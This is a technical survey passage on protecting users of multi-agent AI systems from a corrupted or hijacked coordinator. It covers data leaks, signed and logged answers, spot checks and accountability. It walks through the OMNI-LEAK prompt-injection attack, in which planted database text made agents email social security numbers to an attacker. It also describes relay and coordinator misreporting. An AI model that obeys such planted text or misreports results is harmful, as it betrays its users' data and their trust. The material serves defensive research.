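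## What can be kept confidential from a corrupted coordinator?

Budgets limit how many messages a corrupted coordinator can send, but it needs only one to pass on a secret. In the buyer's case, four kinds of information need protection.

| Information | Example | Can the coordinator read it if every channel is encrypted? |
|---|---|---|
| What the user told the coordinator | The buyer would pay up to 500 euros | Yes |
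| What responders sent it | B's quote of 410 euros | Yes |
| What responders kept | The part costs B 360 euros to make | No, unless B's agent reveals it |
| What passes in sessions it is not part of | B's talks with its steel supplier | No, as long as both ends are honest |

Channel encryption lets only the two endpoints read what they send each other. The coordinator is an endpoint for the first two kinds of information, and B's software encrypts the 410 for the coordinator to read. MAGIQ's confidentiality guarantee has the same limit, since it protects a session only from outsiders.

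A leak can cost the buyer money even if the final report is true. If the coordinator tells B that the other quotes are 455 and 520, B can raise its price from 410 to 450 and still win the order.

Whether the third kind stays confidential depends on B. If B's agent has no access to the cost of 360, it can't reveal the figure, whatever it is asked. If the agent can look it up, confidentiality depends on access rules and on how well the agent's model resists manipulation.

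### How OMNI-LEAK got past access control

Naik and colleagues tested such access rules in a system with a coordinator and two responders. One responder, the SQL agent, turned questions into database queries, and the other sent emails. The database had a public table of employees and a private table with their social security numbers. The SQL agent's read access depended on who was using the system. For an ordinary user, it could not open the private table or even learn that the table existed.

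The attacker had no access to the private table, but could write to the public one. The attack then worked as follows.

1. The attacker puts an instruction in the field for a department's name.
2. An employee with full access asks a harmless question, such as which department Mark works in.
3. The SQL agent reads the planted text, follows it and fetches the social security numbers, which this employee is allowed to see.
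4. It returns them to the coordinator with a request to email them to an "audit" address.
5. The coordinator passes the request to the email agent, which sends the numbers to the attacker.

No step broke an access rule. The SQL agent read the private table for someone entitled to read it, and the email agent was allowed to send email.

Naik and colleagues ran ten versions of the planted text 3,000 times per model and report the average number of user questions per leak. GPT-4.1-mini leaked once in 4 to 9 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash once in 9 to 20, and GPT-4.1 once in 17 to 56. o4-mini leaked about once in 500 in one condition and never in the others. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked in this set-up, but it leaked once in 78 to 500 questions in a variant without the email agent, where the planted text was an instruction to put the private data into the public table.

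A careful coordinator did little to prevent leaks when the SQL agent used a weaker model. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the coordinator and GPT-4.1-mini as the responders, the system leaked once in 6 to 16 questions. The weaker model had paraphrased the planted instruction, so the coordinator could no longer detect that it was suspicious.

All five models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The rates also matter less under full corruption, because a coordinator that the adversary controls doesn't need planted text. It can wait for an employee with full access, ask the SQL agent for the numbers itself, and send them anywhere.

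### Permitted data, forbidden recipient

Suppose B's rule is that the buyer's coordinator may see its price but C may not. B checks that it is talking to the coordinator and sends its price, 410. The coordinator then includes the price in its next message to C. B's rule covers the messages B sends, and C's rules cover who may contact C, which the coordinator is allowed to do. Nobody can apply B's restriction on C, because B never sends C a message.

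Labels could help only if the coordinator is honest. B could mark the price "not for competitors", and the coordinator's software could block any message to C that contains it, but a corrupted coordinator would remove the label.

Data also reaches the wrong agents when nobody attacks. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, ran 485 tasks from business, finance, healthcare and law with different numbers and arrangements of agents. In 34% to 39% of tasks with one coordinator and six workers, protected data reached an agent that the original task didn't include. In a hierarchy of seven agents, this happened in 50% to 52% of tasks. Adding agents mostly changed who received the data, while the share of tasks with any leak stayed between 61% and 63%.

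The RECONS filter checks each message between agents and removes a value only if the recipient may not have it. It cut the remaining leaks from 96.7% to 29.25%. Removing every sensitive value did about as well, at 28.3%, but let through only 20.5% of the permitted disclosures, against 94.1% for RECONS. Nearly all the values that still leaked with RECONS were ones its detector missed. RECONS looks like a good defence against leaks by an honest but careless coordinator. If the filter ran on the coordinator's machine, a corrupted coordinator would skip it, and B can't run it instead because B doesn't see what goes to C.

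### Three harmless answers

A responder can also follow a sensible rule for every answer and still help reveal a secret. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives an example in which, roughly, a coordinator asks three agents about customer 4417.

- The shop's agent answers that 4417 bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test.
- The insurer's agent answers that 4417 has never claimed for a heart condition.
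- The customer directory's agent answers that 4417 is John.

The first two answers are about number 4417, and the third gives only a name. Linked by that number, they suggest that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is worried that he has one. None of the three agents had this information, so none could have refused to reveal it. Two answers are enough in a similar example from Ko and colleagues. A payroll agent gives the highest salary in a department and a personnel agent names the person who earns the most, which together reveal that person's salary.

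*Agents That Know Too Much*, a 2026 survey of privacy in language-model agents, calls this composition and describes it as the outcome that checks on individual steps address least. A coordinator is well placed to do it because its job is to collect answers from several agents.

Patil and colleagues tested defences in 119 scenarios, giving the attacker a correct plan for which agents to ask. When responders using Qwen3-32B or Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned step by step before answering, they blocked only 31% to 39% of the harmful requests. Telling each responder to work out what the questioner might want raised blocking to between 89% and 97%, but harmless tasks succeeded only 53% to 62% of the time. The best compromise was a vote in which the responders pooled their records of past questions and any one of them could veto an answer. This blocked 86% to 90% of harmful requests, and 66% to 70% of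 harmless tasks succeeded.

Competing suppliers are unlikely to pool their records, so the vote fits a single company better than it fits B, C and D.

Joining answers may also reveal secrets less often in practice than these scenarios suggest, because Patil and colleagues designed the pieces to fit together. Ogundoyin and Ikram checked 172,949 pairs of agents for a secret that neither agent had but both together revealed. A model flagged 503 pairs, and a manual check rejected all of them. The danger probably depends on whether the answers share something that links them, such as a customer number.

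### Adding noise to the answers

Differential privacy limits what answers reveal even when somebody joins them. A responder adds random noise to each answer, so that the answer would be almost as likely if any one person's data were missing. Let x be the data with John's record and x′ the same data without it. A way of answering, M, is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible answer y,

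Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = y],

and the same holds with x and x′ swapped. A smaller ε means more privacy. If a coordinator asks an insurer how many of its customers have a heart condition, ε = 0.5 requires noise that moves the count by about 2 on average.

Now suppose k responders hold data about John, and each adds its own independent noise, with privacy budgets ε₁ to ε_k. The probability of a whole set of answers y₁ to y_k is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking John's data out of all k databases changes the first factor by at most e^ε₁, the second by at most e^ε₂, and so on. The product therefore changes by at most

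e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ × … × e^ε_k = e^(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k).

The joint privacy loss is at most the sum of the budgets, a result called basic composition. It holds even if the coordinator chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, because each answer's budget limits the privacy loss from that answer whatever the question was.

For example, suppose an adversary thinks there is a 50% chance that John is in the data. One answer with ε = 0.5 can raise that to at most 62%. Three such answers, with a total loss of 1.5, can raise it to at most 82%. If each of the three responders gives six answers, the total loss is 9 and the bound rises above 99.9%, which leaves John with almost no guaranteed protection.

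B's message budget therefore also limits its privacy loss, but only to each coordinator separately. Two corrupted coordinators can pool the answers they get from B, so B needs a single privacy budget that covers all coordinators.

Adding noise works for counts and averages, but it would ruin a price quote, because the buyer needs the exact figure of 410. Free text is even harder to protect this way. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls differential privacy for chats an open problem and cites an attack that succeeded almost half the time against one system that tried it.

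### Hiding content from the coordinator

The other approach is to keep the coordinator from reading the content at all, but the coordinator can do less of its job as more is hidden from it.

| Method | Can the coordinator still plan? | Can it still summarise? |
|---|---|---|
| Sending less | Yes, with less to go on | Yes, from what it receives |
| Encrypting answers to the user's key | Yes, unless the next step depends on an answer | No |
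| Passing references in place of values | Yes, with the same exception | Only with gaps for the user's software to fill |
| Computing on hidden data | Only steps fixed in advance | No, but it can produce a hidden total or ranking |
| Running the coordinator in attested hardware | Yes | Yes |

The buyer can keep the limit of 500 euros confidential by not sending it, and compare the reported price with it afterwards. In most tasks, it is less clear what can be left out. Kochar and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell which data a request in ordinary language needs, and that an agent's needs may not be known when the task starts. They describe earlier work in which a separate program gives the agent only the data required for the task. To protect against a corrupted coordinator, that program would have to run on the buyer's own machine.

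**Encrypting answers to the user's key.** B can encrypt 410 with the buyer's public key and give the result to the coordinator, which can deliver it but not read it. The buyer's software then decrypts the three quotes and picks the lowest, though comparing three long contracts would be much harder. B must get the buyer's key from a source it trusts, because a corrupted coordinator could substitute its own key and read the quote. B should also sign the quote, since anyone with the buyer's public key can encrypt a false quote of 470.

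Karthikeyan and colleagues built a system in which a tool outside the language model encrypts each piece of data for a person or role, such as "Aaron's manager". A key authority gives the matching private key only to people entitled to it. In their example, an assistant agent should send Aron's salary to his manager, Alice, but confuses Aron with Aaron and sends Aaron's salary instead. Alice can't read it because it is encrypted for Aaron's manager.

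The agents acted correctly in about 84% of 914 test scenarios, and no private data leaked in any scenario. When data had to make four hops between agents, they routed it correctly in only 48% of cases, but the wrong recipients could not read it. The encryption guarantees this confidentiality however badly the models behave, but it relies on correct tags specifying who may read what, a trusted key authority that could itself read everything, and a trustworthy program around each model. The encrypting tool therefore has to run on the responder's machine, out of the coordinator's reach.

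An encrypted answer can still reveal private data if that data determines which answer is returned. Suppose Alice is allowed to see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns over 100,000, and for Bob's otherwise. She is allowed to read either answer, but which one she gets tells her whether Charlie earns over 100,000. Karthikeyan and colleagues prevent this by encrypting a result so that only someone allowed to see all the data used to produce it can read it.

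**Passing references.** B can send the coordinator a label such as "quote 7" instead of a price. The buyer's software later sends the label directly to B and gets the price back. References can also hide identities. *Distributed Agent Reasoning Across Independent Systems With Strict Data Locality* (2025) proposes that each organisation keep its own records and refer to people by tokens computed with a secret key. The organisations can still match their records, but a coordinator without the key can't find John's token by trying names.

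But John's token has to be the same everywhere for the matching to work, so a coordinator that sees the tokens can join on them just as it joined on 4417. It would learn that somebody without a diagnosis is testing their heart, but not their name. One more answer linking the token to a name would then be enough to identify John.

**Computing on hidden data.** Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Combining two ciphertexts gives a ciphertext of the combined messages, such as their sum (*Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents*, 2026). In a threshold version, several parties have to cooperate to decrypt anything. A coordinator could in principle sort the three encrypted quotes and send the buyer the lowest without learning any price.

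Computing on encrypted data is slow. Karthikeyan and colleagues needed about 150 seconds to sort 50 encrypted numbers on a machine with four virtual processors. That is at least four times as long as the language models took for a whole two-agent task in MAGIQ's tests. To read suppliers' conditions in encrypted form, a coordinator would have to run a language model on them, which takes far more arithmetic than sorting.

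Secret sharing is more efficient for simple sums. Each supplier splits its price into two random-looking numbers whose sum matches the price in the last four digits, and sends one number to each of two servers.

| Supplier | Price | Server 1 | Server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 410 | 7,300 | 3,110 |
| C | 455 | 2,180 | 8,275 |
| D | 520 | 9,640 | 880 |
| Last four digits of the sum | 1,385 | 9,120 | 2,265 |

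The buyer adds 9,120 and 2,265, keeps the last four digits, and gets 1,385, the correct total. Neither server learns any price. The coordinator could be one of the servers, as long as the adversary doesn't control the other. Finding the lowest price is harder than adding, because the servers have to exchange more messages to compare hidden numbers. Ko and colleagues say the overhead of such methods is often orders of magnitude, but give no measurements.

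Neither technique by itself ensures that the coordinator does the right calculation. It could return the highest encrypted quote, and the ciphertext would look no different. Ko and colleagues describe a related problem at the user's end. A patient who decrypts a prescription can change the dose, and no agent can contradict them because none saw the original.

Attested hardware can run the coordinator's model in a protected part of a processor, prove to others which program is running, and keep the machine's operator from reading the data. The protected hardware becomes the endpoint. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. It also notes that users still have to trust the cloud provider to guard the machine against physical attacks. Even on this hardware, a planted instruction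 can cause the model to reveal the data.

### What the coordinator learns without reading anything

Even if B encrypts every answer for the buyer, the coordinator can see how long the answers are, when they arrive and how many B is willing to send.

Encryption normally preserves length, so "410 euros" produces a shorter message than an explanation that the part is out of stock until March. To hide the difference, B can pad every answer to the same size. If that size is 4 kilobytes, six answers take 24 kilobytes, much less than MAGIQ already needs to set up a session.

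Timing is harder to hide. If B's agent takes 2 seconds to answer when the part is in stock and 20 when it has to ask the steel supplier, the coordinator can tell which happened. B could make every answer take 20 seconds, but six answers would then use two of the five minutes B allows.

B can't hide its budgets, since the handshake reveals them. If B allows regular customers 50 messages and strangers six, the number shows how B classifies this buyer. In the formal model that Avizheh and colleagues use, the adversary also learns every pair of agents that the Provider authorises. A corrupted coordinator may therefore find out that C has contacted B's steel supplier, though not what they discussed.

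It is unclear how much an agent's behaviour reveals in practice. Ogundoyin and Ikram compared 244 pairs of runs that differed only in one secret value, and had a program guess which was which from 33 features, such as the number of tool calls. It was right 56.6% of the time after five turns and 50% after twenty. They attribute the small early advantage to how they generated the pairs, and found no confirmed leak. But their tools gave scripted answers, so the test would have missed a leak like B's slow reply when the part is out of stock.

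## Can the user detect that a result was replaced?

With MAGIQ alone, the buyer can't detect that a result was replaced, because the coordinator delivers the result and B's quote has only a MAC. To detect a replacement, the buyer needs either evidence the coordinator could not have forged or a way to hear from the suppliers that is outside the coordinator's control.

The simplest such evidence is B's digital signature on its answer. How much the signature exposes depends on exactly what B signs.

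### Building a signed response

Suppose B signs only the words "410 euros". The coordinator can no longer report 470 as B's price unless it already has B's signature on 470. It may well have one from an earlier quote. If B signed a quote of 470 last month, the coordinator can present it today, and the signature is still valid.

To prevent this, the buyer's software picks a new long random number r for each task, the coordinator passes it to B, and B signs it along with the price. Last month's quote contains a different number, so the buyer's software rejects it. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes signed answers from hosted language models that can include such a number.

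The coordinator can also get a fresh, genuine quote of 470 from B by asking for next-day delivery. B should therefore sign a hash of the request too. The coordinator must then show the buyer a request that matches the hash, and the buyer can see that it asks for next-day delivery. Someone has to read the request, because the coordinator wrote it and the buyer can't work out the right hash in advance.

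If the coordinator asks the right question five times and passes on the answer it prefers, all the fields described so far will still be correct. B can help expose this by numbering its answers. A buyer who receives answer 4 knows that three are missing, but one who receives answer 1 can't tell whether four more followed, so the safe rule is to accept only answer 1. If B's agent quotes 470 one time in ten, this rule cuts the coordinator's chance of getting a quote of 470 from 41% to 10%, but it also rules out honest follow-up questions.

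B has to number its answers by task, or the coordinator could restart the count by opening a new session. That requires a task identifier. B's signature is then

σ = Sign_B(task, r, H(request), answer, i),

where i is the number of the answer.

| What B signs | Replacement it exposes |
|---|---|
| The answer | 470 in place of 410, or a quote that B never gave |
| The fresh value r | Last month's quote |
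| The hash of the request | A next-day price presented as the price for delivery in two weeks |
| The number i | The fourth of five answers |
| The task identifier | A quote from another of the buyer's tasks, or a count that restarts with each session |

The coordinator can still rehearse under a made-up task identifier, trying different wordings until B's agent answers 470, and then use that wording once under the real identifier. If the buyer signed the real identifier, B could refuse made-up ones, but an adversary with its own account at B could still rehearse as another customer.

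Adding these signatures to MAGIQ would take little extra work or time, since Avizheh and colleagues already give every agent a signing key and signing takes under two milliseconds. But each key can make only 65,536 signatures, so at a thousand answers a day B would need a new one after about two months.

### Signed answers in tests

*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar signature against dishonest relays. Relays are services that forward an agent's requests to a model provider, and they can read and change everything they forward. The researchers first had a relay rewrite part of the model's answer so that the agent produced weakened code. On the APPS programming benchmark, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakness. The developer saw a normal-looking change to the code and passing tests.

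In the sign-c defence, the model provider signs the session, the turn, a hash of the request and a hash of the tool calls in the answer. A small program beside the agent checks the signature before the agent acts. With Claude Opus 4.6 on the AgentDojo benchmark, the attack succeeded 75% of the time without a defence and never with sign-c. The program accepted every unaltered answer and added 0.0167% to the response time. However, detecting a replaced answer does not restore the original. On one of the four task sets, the agent completed 76% of its tasks under attack with sign-c, compared with 95% without an attack.

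Honest relays often reformat messages, for example by reordering fields, which would invalidate a signature over the raw bytes. sign-c therefore converts the tool calls to a standard form before hashing them. A dishonest relay might remove the signature and claim that the provider never signs, so the checking program has to know in advance which providers do. Guan's design lets the client mark a signature as required, and a service that can't supply one should return an error. The buyer likewise needs to get a list of the suppliers that sign, and their public keys, from someone other than the coordinator.

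These results only partly apply to coordinators. The agent's side signs its request, so the provider can tell if a relay changed it. But a coordinator is supposed to write new requests and condense the answers, not just forward the agent's request as a relay does. Also, sign-c leaves ordinary prose unsigned, and most of a coordinator's report is prose.

The added time also looks acceptable when the agents have different owners. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026), one agent found another through its Agent Card and gave it work. Adding signed evidence of who released the output and who authorised the request raised the average task time from 770.8 to 813.1 milliseconds, or about 5%. All 30 tasks passed verification.

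### The missing quote

Suppose B, C and D sign their quotes of 410, 455 and 520 euros. The coordinator discards B's quote and reports that C is the cheapest at 455, attaching the signed quotes from C and D. Every signature is valid, every fresh value is correct, and both answers have the number 1.

To notice the gap, the buyer has to know who should have answered. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) measures the completeness of a set of receipts as

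ρ = |expected ∩ received| / |expected|.

A buyer who expects receipts from B, C and D but receives them only from C and D gets ρ = 2/3. If the buyer has no list of expected agents, ρ is defined as 1 whenever any receipts arrive, so every bundle would count as complete. A list written by the coordinator doesn't help, because a corrupted coordinator would leave B off it.

If the buyer knows the suppliers, it can name them in the task and reject any report that doesn't include a signed reply from each of them. A supplier with nothing to offer should sign a refusal, because otherwise the coordinator could leave out B's quote and claim that B had declined. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* similarly keeps a record of actions that the system blocked or the agent abandoned. If the task is to find suppliers, there is no list to check the report against. The buyer can demand at least three quotes, but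 the coordinator can still pick the three most expensive suppliers.

Omissions are easier to detect when agents pass a task along a chain. In the protocol from *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, the user signs the task, its deadline and the set of allowed agents. Each agent then signs a message that contains a hash of the previous one, so removing a message from the middle breaks the chain. But the quotes from B, C and D don't refer to one another, so a coordinator can remove any of them without breaking a link. The set of allowed agents doesn't expose a missing quote either, because it restricts who may answer without requiring anyone to answer.

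### True answers, false summary

The coordinator can also pass on all three signed quotes but make up a record of late deliveries for B to justify recommending C. If the buyer only wants the lowest price, their software can pick the lowest signed price and ignore the recommendation. But if the choice depends on three long contracts, the buyer can check the coordinator's summary only by redoing much of its work.

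A signature on the summary itself doesn't help. In *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), an orchestrator extracts requirements from a text and signs the resulting list for other agents. When the experimenters inserted errors before the orchestrator signed, all 129 faulty lists passed verification. In Guan's design, trusted intermediaries sign a receipt whenever they rewrite an answer, but Guan states that the receipt does not prove the rewriting correct.

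The user can also rerun the coordinator's model on the same quotes and compare the summaries, but this tells the user little unless the suppliers signed the quotes. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) points out that a rerun shows only that an agent processed the input it received, and that input may be false.

Summaries are easier to check in small pieces. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) recommends splitting an agent's output into narrow claims, each with its own receipt. A buyer who required this would ask for the source of "B has a record of late deliveries" and find that there was none. However, the text becomes clumsier. When the experimenters asked a model for summaries in this form, it wrote 857 sentences of about 7 words each, up from 181 of about 16, which roughly doubled the length. It is unclear from the paper whether readers would want this. A report made of true, well-sourced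 sentences can also leave out the one that favours B.

### Sello, or receipts that bypass the coordinator

Signed quotes reach the buyer only if the coordinator forwards them. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a protocol called Sello that sends the evidence by another route. The service that an agent calls signs a receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. Here the buyer is the owner and B is the service.

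B has to know whose key to encrypt with, and it can't trust the coordinator to tell it. Sello puts the buyer's public encryption key into the authorisation token that the coordinator must present. The issuer signs the token, so the coordinator can't substitute its own key, provided the adversary doesn't control the issuer.

1. The coordinator sends B a request with the token.
2. B verifies the issuer's signature and takes the buyer's key from the token.
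3. B answers the request or refuses it.
4. B writes a receipt with the agent's identifier, the type of action, a hash of the request, a hash of the answer, the outcome and the time.
5. B encrypts the receipt with the buyer's key. It then signs the encrypted receipt together with a readable header, which contains a hash of the token.
6. B submits the result to a log, usually one that the token names, and the log returns a proof that it has entered the receipt.
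7. The buyer later searches the logs for the token's hash, checks the log's proof and B's signature, and decrypts the receipt.

The log is a Merkle tree that can only grow. Independent witnesses sign its root, so the log's operator cannot change or delete an entry without being detected.

If the coordinator throws away B's quote, B's receipt is still in the log, and the buyer can ask why the report doesn't mention B. If the coordinator asks B for a quote five times, the log contains five receipts.

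The receipt contains only hashes, so the buyer can't read B's quote from it. To check a reported quote of 470, the buyer needs B's raw answer, which they can hash and compare with the receipt. The hashes will differ if the coordinator hands over a forged answer, and if it hands over nothing, the buyer has to ask B. If B's answer were just a number, the buyer could find it by hashing guesses until one matched, but a full sentence has too many possible wordings.

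Figuera uses hashes to keep receipts small and to limit what the owner can reconstruct from them. The format also lets the service add fields of its choice. B could put the price in one of them, and only the buyer could read it because the receipt is encrypted. For short answers, this seems better than a hash.

**Security.** Figuera makes four claims, with informal arguments in place of a formal proof:

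- Nobody can change a receipt without invalidating the signature.
- Someone who reads the log cannot read the receipts.
- An adversary who controls the agent and its operator cannot forge a receipt without a service's signing key.
- Nobody can alter or remove a logged receipt undetected.

Anyone can see from the header which service signed a receipt and which receipts belong to the same token. A thief with B's signing key could forge receipts until B revoked the key. The buyer then rejects receipts that entered the log after the revocation. Sello dates receipts by the log's clock, because a thief could write any date into the receipt itself.

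On a laptop with an Apple M2 processor, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. Each signed receipt is 467 bytes, and a buyer could check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds. Figuera ran these tests with a simulated log on the same machine, so the figures exclude network delay. B can answer before publishing to the log so that the log doesn't slow the task, but a buyer who searches immediately may then find nothing.

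**Suppression.** If the coordinator never contacts B, there is no receipt. Figuera suggests that selected services could publish receipts at regular intervals, whether or not the agent calls them, so that a gap would be a warning. The current version does not include this. These receipts would help the buyer notice a blocked route to the log but would not reveal that the coordinator never asked B for a price.

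**Colluding services.** If D works with the coordinator, D can sign a receipt for an exchange that never took place. Figuera suggests comparing receipts from all the services involved in an action, but no other service can confirm D's quote.

**Incomplete retrieval.** A log can prove that it contains a receipt, but not that it has returned every matching one. If 20 receipts match and the log returns only 10, those 10 still pass every check. Sigstore Rekor, the log that Sello uses for now, may need additional software to search by token hash. Figuera lists three remedies: the log could sign a statement that its list is complete, the buyer could download the whole log, or services could publish in several independent logs.

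Figuera puts Sello's adoption in 2026 at zero, because services gain nothing by issuing receipts. Regulation could change this, as could payment systems that pay only services that issue receipts. Suppliers may have a better reason to issue them than most services do, since B can lose an order if its quote is dropped.

Figuera compares Sello with seven similar systems and concludes that none of them combines signing by the called service, encryption to the owner, a public log and a search by the owner. That combination may be new, but signing by the called service is not. Figuera says all seven systems lack it, yet describes one of them, Signet, as having the called server sign receipts for its responses with its own key.

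### Receipts from the agent's own software

The software around the coordinator's model can also make receipts. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, in which this software carries out every tool call. For each call, it records the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results and some key facts, and adds a MAC made with a key that the model doesn't have. It then compares the model's report with these receipts, which would reveal an error if, for example, an email search found three messages and the model reported five.

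Basu tested this on 1,800 constructed scenarios, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. By Basu's count, the system detected 91% of the errors. It raised false alarms in 4% of the clean scenarios and took about 12 milliseconds per response. Detection rates for the six error types ranged from 78.4% for invented sources to 94.2% for invented tool calls. All six types were equally common, so the overall rate should equal the average of the six rates, which is 87%. The reported 91% therefore looks slightly too high.

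NabaOS can also detect omissions without a list from the user. Every call passes through the same software, so the software can check whether a report ignores any of them. If D hides an instruction in its quote and the coordinator's model then leaves out B, the receipt for B's quote remains unused.

These receipts protect against a mistaken or hijacked model, but only while the coordinator's software is uncompromised. An adversary with full control of the coordinator has the MAC key, so it can forge a receipt for a quote of 470 that B never gave and delete the one for 410. The buyer would also need that key to check the MAC. *Signed but Not Safe* gives the buyer's need for the key as a reason to replace MACs with a separate signing key for each agent, but a fully corrupted coordinator would have those signing keys too.

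*VET Your Agent* (2025) aims for evidence that does not depend on the agent's host. Its rule is to accept an output only if it appears in a valid record of the agent's execution. For the buyer, that record would have to include evidence from B, C and D, since the coordinator could make up the rest.

### The arithmetic of spot checks

Even if no supplier signs anything, the buyer can contact a few of them directly and compare. Suppose a larger task has 20 subtasks, the coordinator has altered the answers to a of them, and the buyer rechecks k at random. The chance of finding at least one altered answer is

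P = 1 − C(20 − a, k) / C(20, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one altered answer and five checks, P is 5/20, or 25%. With four altered answers, it is

1 − (16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 72%.

| Subtasks rechecked | One altered | Two altered | Four altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 45% | 72% |
| 10 | 50% | 76% | 96% |
| 15 | 75% | 95% | 99.9% |

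The buyer would have to recheck 19 of the 20 answers to have a 95% chance of finding a single altered one. An adversary often needs to alter only one, since changing B's price is enough to redirect the order.

Spot checks are more likely to catch a corrupted coordinator over many tasks than in one. If the coordinator alters one of 20 answers in every task and the buyer rechecks five at random, the coordinator has a 75% chance of going undetected in one task, but only about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) over ten. That may deter an operator who wants to keep the buyer as a customer, but it gives little protection for a single large order.

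Many answers could also be false even if a few checks come out clean. If a share ε of a large number of answers is false, n random checks all come out clean with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. After n clean checks, the buyer can therefore be 95% confident only that ε is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This limit is 45% after five clean checks, and it takes 59 to bring it below 5%. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* uses a bound of this form for checks that rerun an agent's computation.

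The buyer can do better by checking the prices that the coordinator would benefit from misstating. If the report recommends C at 455 and lists B at 470, a coordinator that favours C has a reason to raise B's price but not to misstate C's. If it did raise B's price, one call to B would reveal that. The buyer can also call a supplier that the report doesn't mention, which can reveal a missing quote even if the coordinator never asked for it.

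The buyer should choose which suppliers to call only after receiving the report. If the coordinator knew the choice in advance, it could alter only the other suppliers' answers. The buyer should also get the suppliers' addresses from a source other than the coordinator. Even then, a supplier that works with the coordinator will confirm the false answer.

### Answers that vary between runs

Asking again works badly if an honest agent might give a different answer. Suppose B's agent quotes 410 nine times out of ten and 470 otherwise. Two honest runs will disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. If the buyer rechecks five answers that vary this much, there is a 63% chance of at least one mismatch even if every agent is honest. In Basu's experiments, running the model twice and flagging every difference caught 45% of the planted errors and raised false alarms in 12% of the clean scenarios.

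Asking again works as a check when the answer should be the same every time, such as a sum, a database record or a price from a fixed list. Basu's system reruns only computations of this kind. If the wording varies but the price should stay the same, the buyer can compare only the prices.

For other text, the buyer would have to reproduce the random choices the model made. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions Token-DiFR, a method that shares the random seed and compares the output with that of a trusted copy of the model. B would have to disclose its seed, and the buyer would need access to the same model and input. That is realistic within one company, but few suppliers would share the data behind their prices.

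Wu and colleagues used a statistical test, sending the same knowledge questions to the official services and to 20 relays offering GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, and comparing how often the answers were correct. Nine relays differed enough from the official services to be flagged. When they repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model, seven combinations gained or lost a flag.

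In simulations where a relay replaced only a tenth of Claude Opus 5's answers with answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, the test detected the substitution 94% of the time. When the replacements came from a model called Luna, the detection rate was 2%. The test always detected the substitution when every answer was replaced. Such statistics can reveal that a coordinator routinely swaps one model's answers for another's, but they can't verify an individual result, such as whether B really quoted 470 on Tuesday.

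The buyer can avoid this problem by asking B for a copy of its earlier answer instead of a new one. B's software looks up the task identifier and returns the stored text, which the buyer can compare word for word with what the coordinator passed on. This works even though B's model might answer differently now or B may have changed its price. B has to keep its answers, but it doesn't have to run the model again. Unless B published a receipt at the time, it could also cheat by claiming to have quoted 410 after learning that 470 lost the order.

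## Who can be held accountable, and with what evidence?

Suppose the buyer ordered from C at 455 euros because the coordinator reported B's price as 470. The buyer later learns that B quoted 410 and wants the 45-euro difference back.

B and the coordinator can use the MACs to tell who sent each message in their session, but a court needs evidence that only one party could have produced. Even that evidence identifies only a key. Whether a person deserves blame depends on who controlled the key and whether they could have prevented the harm.

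*Distributed Security* (2026) requires an accountable system to have a procedure that detects misbehaviour, cryptographic evidence that any third party can verify, and a way to impose consequences, such as a fine or a loss of reputation.

### A judge who never blames the innocent

Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2010), in *Accountability*, proposed a general definition of accountability and applied it to contract signing, voting and auctions. They add a judge to the protocol, which is a procedure that reads the evidence and states who misbehaved. The designer writes rules of the form "if this goes wrong, the judge must blame one of these parties". The judge must be fair, which means never blaming a party that followed the protocol, and complete, which means blaming somebody the rules allow whenever a listed failure occurs. A judge is useful only if it has both properties, since either one alone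 can be met by blaming nobody or blaming everybody. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015) points out that the definition takes the list of rules as given. If the designer leaves out a type of failure, the judge is not required to blame anyone for it.

Graf, Küsters and Rausch (2022), in *AUC*, write verdicts as formulas, where dis(X) means that X is dishonest. A verdict is fair if it is true. The verdict dis(coordinator) blames one party by name. The verdict dis(coordinator) ∨ dis(B) means that at least one of the two is dishonest, which is much less useful because it doesn't show whom a court should fine.

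Graf and colleagues also distinguish a public judge, which uses only information that anyone can obtain, from a local judge, which belongs to one participant and can use that participant's private data. In their voting example, Alice's local judge can detect that the ballot she cast is missing from the public board. Similarly, if B saw the coordinator's report, it would know that 470 was false but could not necessarily convince anyone else.

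Verifiability is a weaker property that requires the judge only to reject a bad run, not to identify the culprit. In *Cryptographic Security Analysis of E-voting Systems*, Küsters and Müller (2017) explain that the judge may accept a bad run with probability at most δ. This bound can rarely be zero, because some voters never check their ballots. Similarly, a buyer who rechecks five of 20 answers has δ = 0.75 against a coordinator that alters one answer. Küsters and Müller recommend that voting systems aim for accountability instead. The buyer has reason to want it too, because they can't tell whom to stop dealing with if they know only that a report is false.

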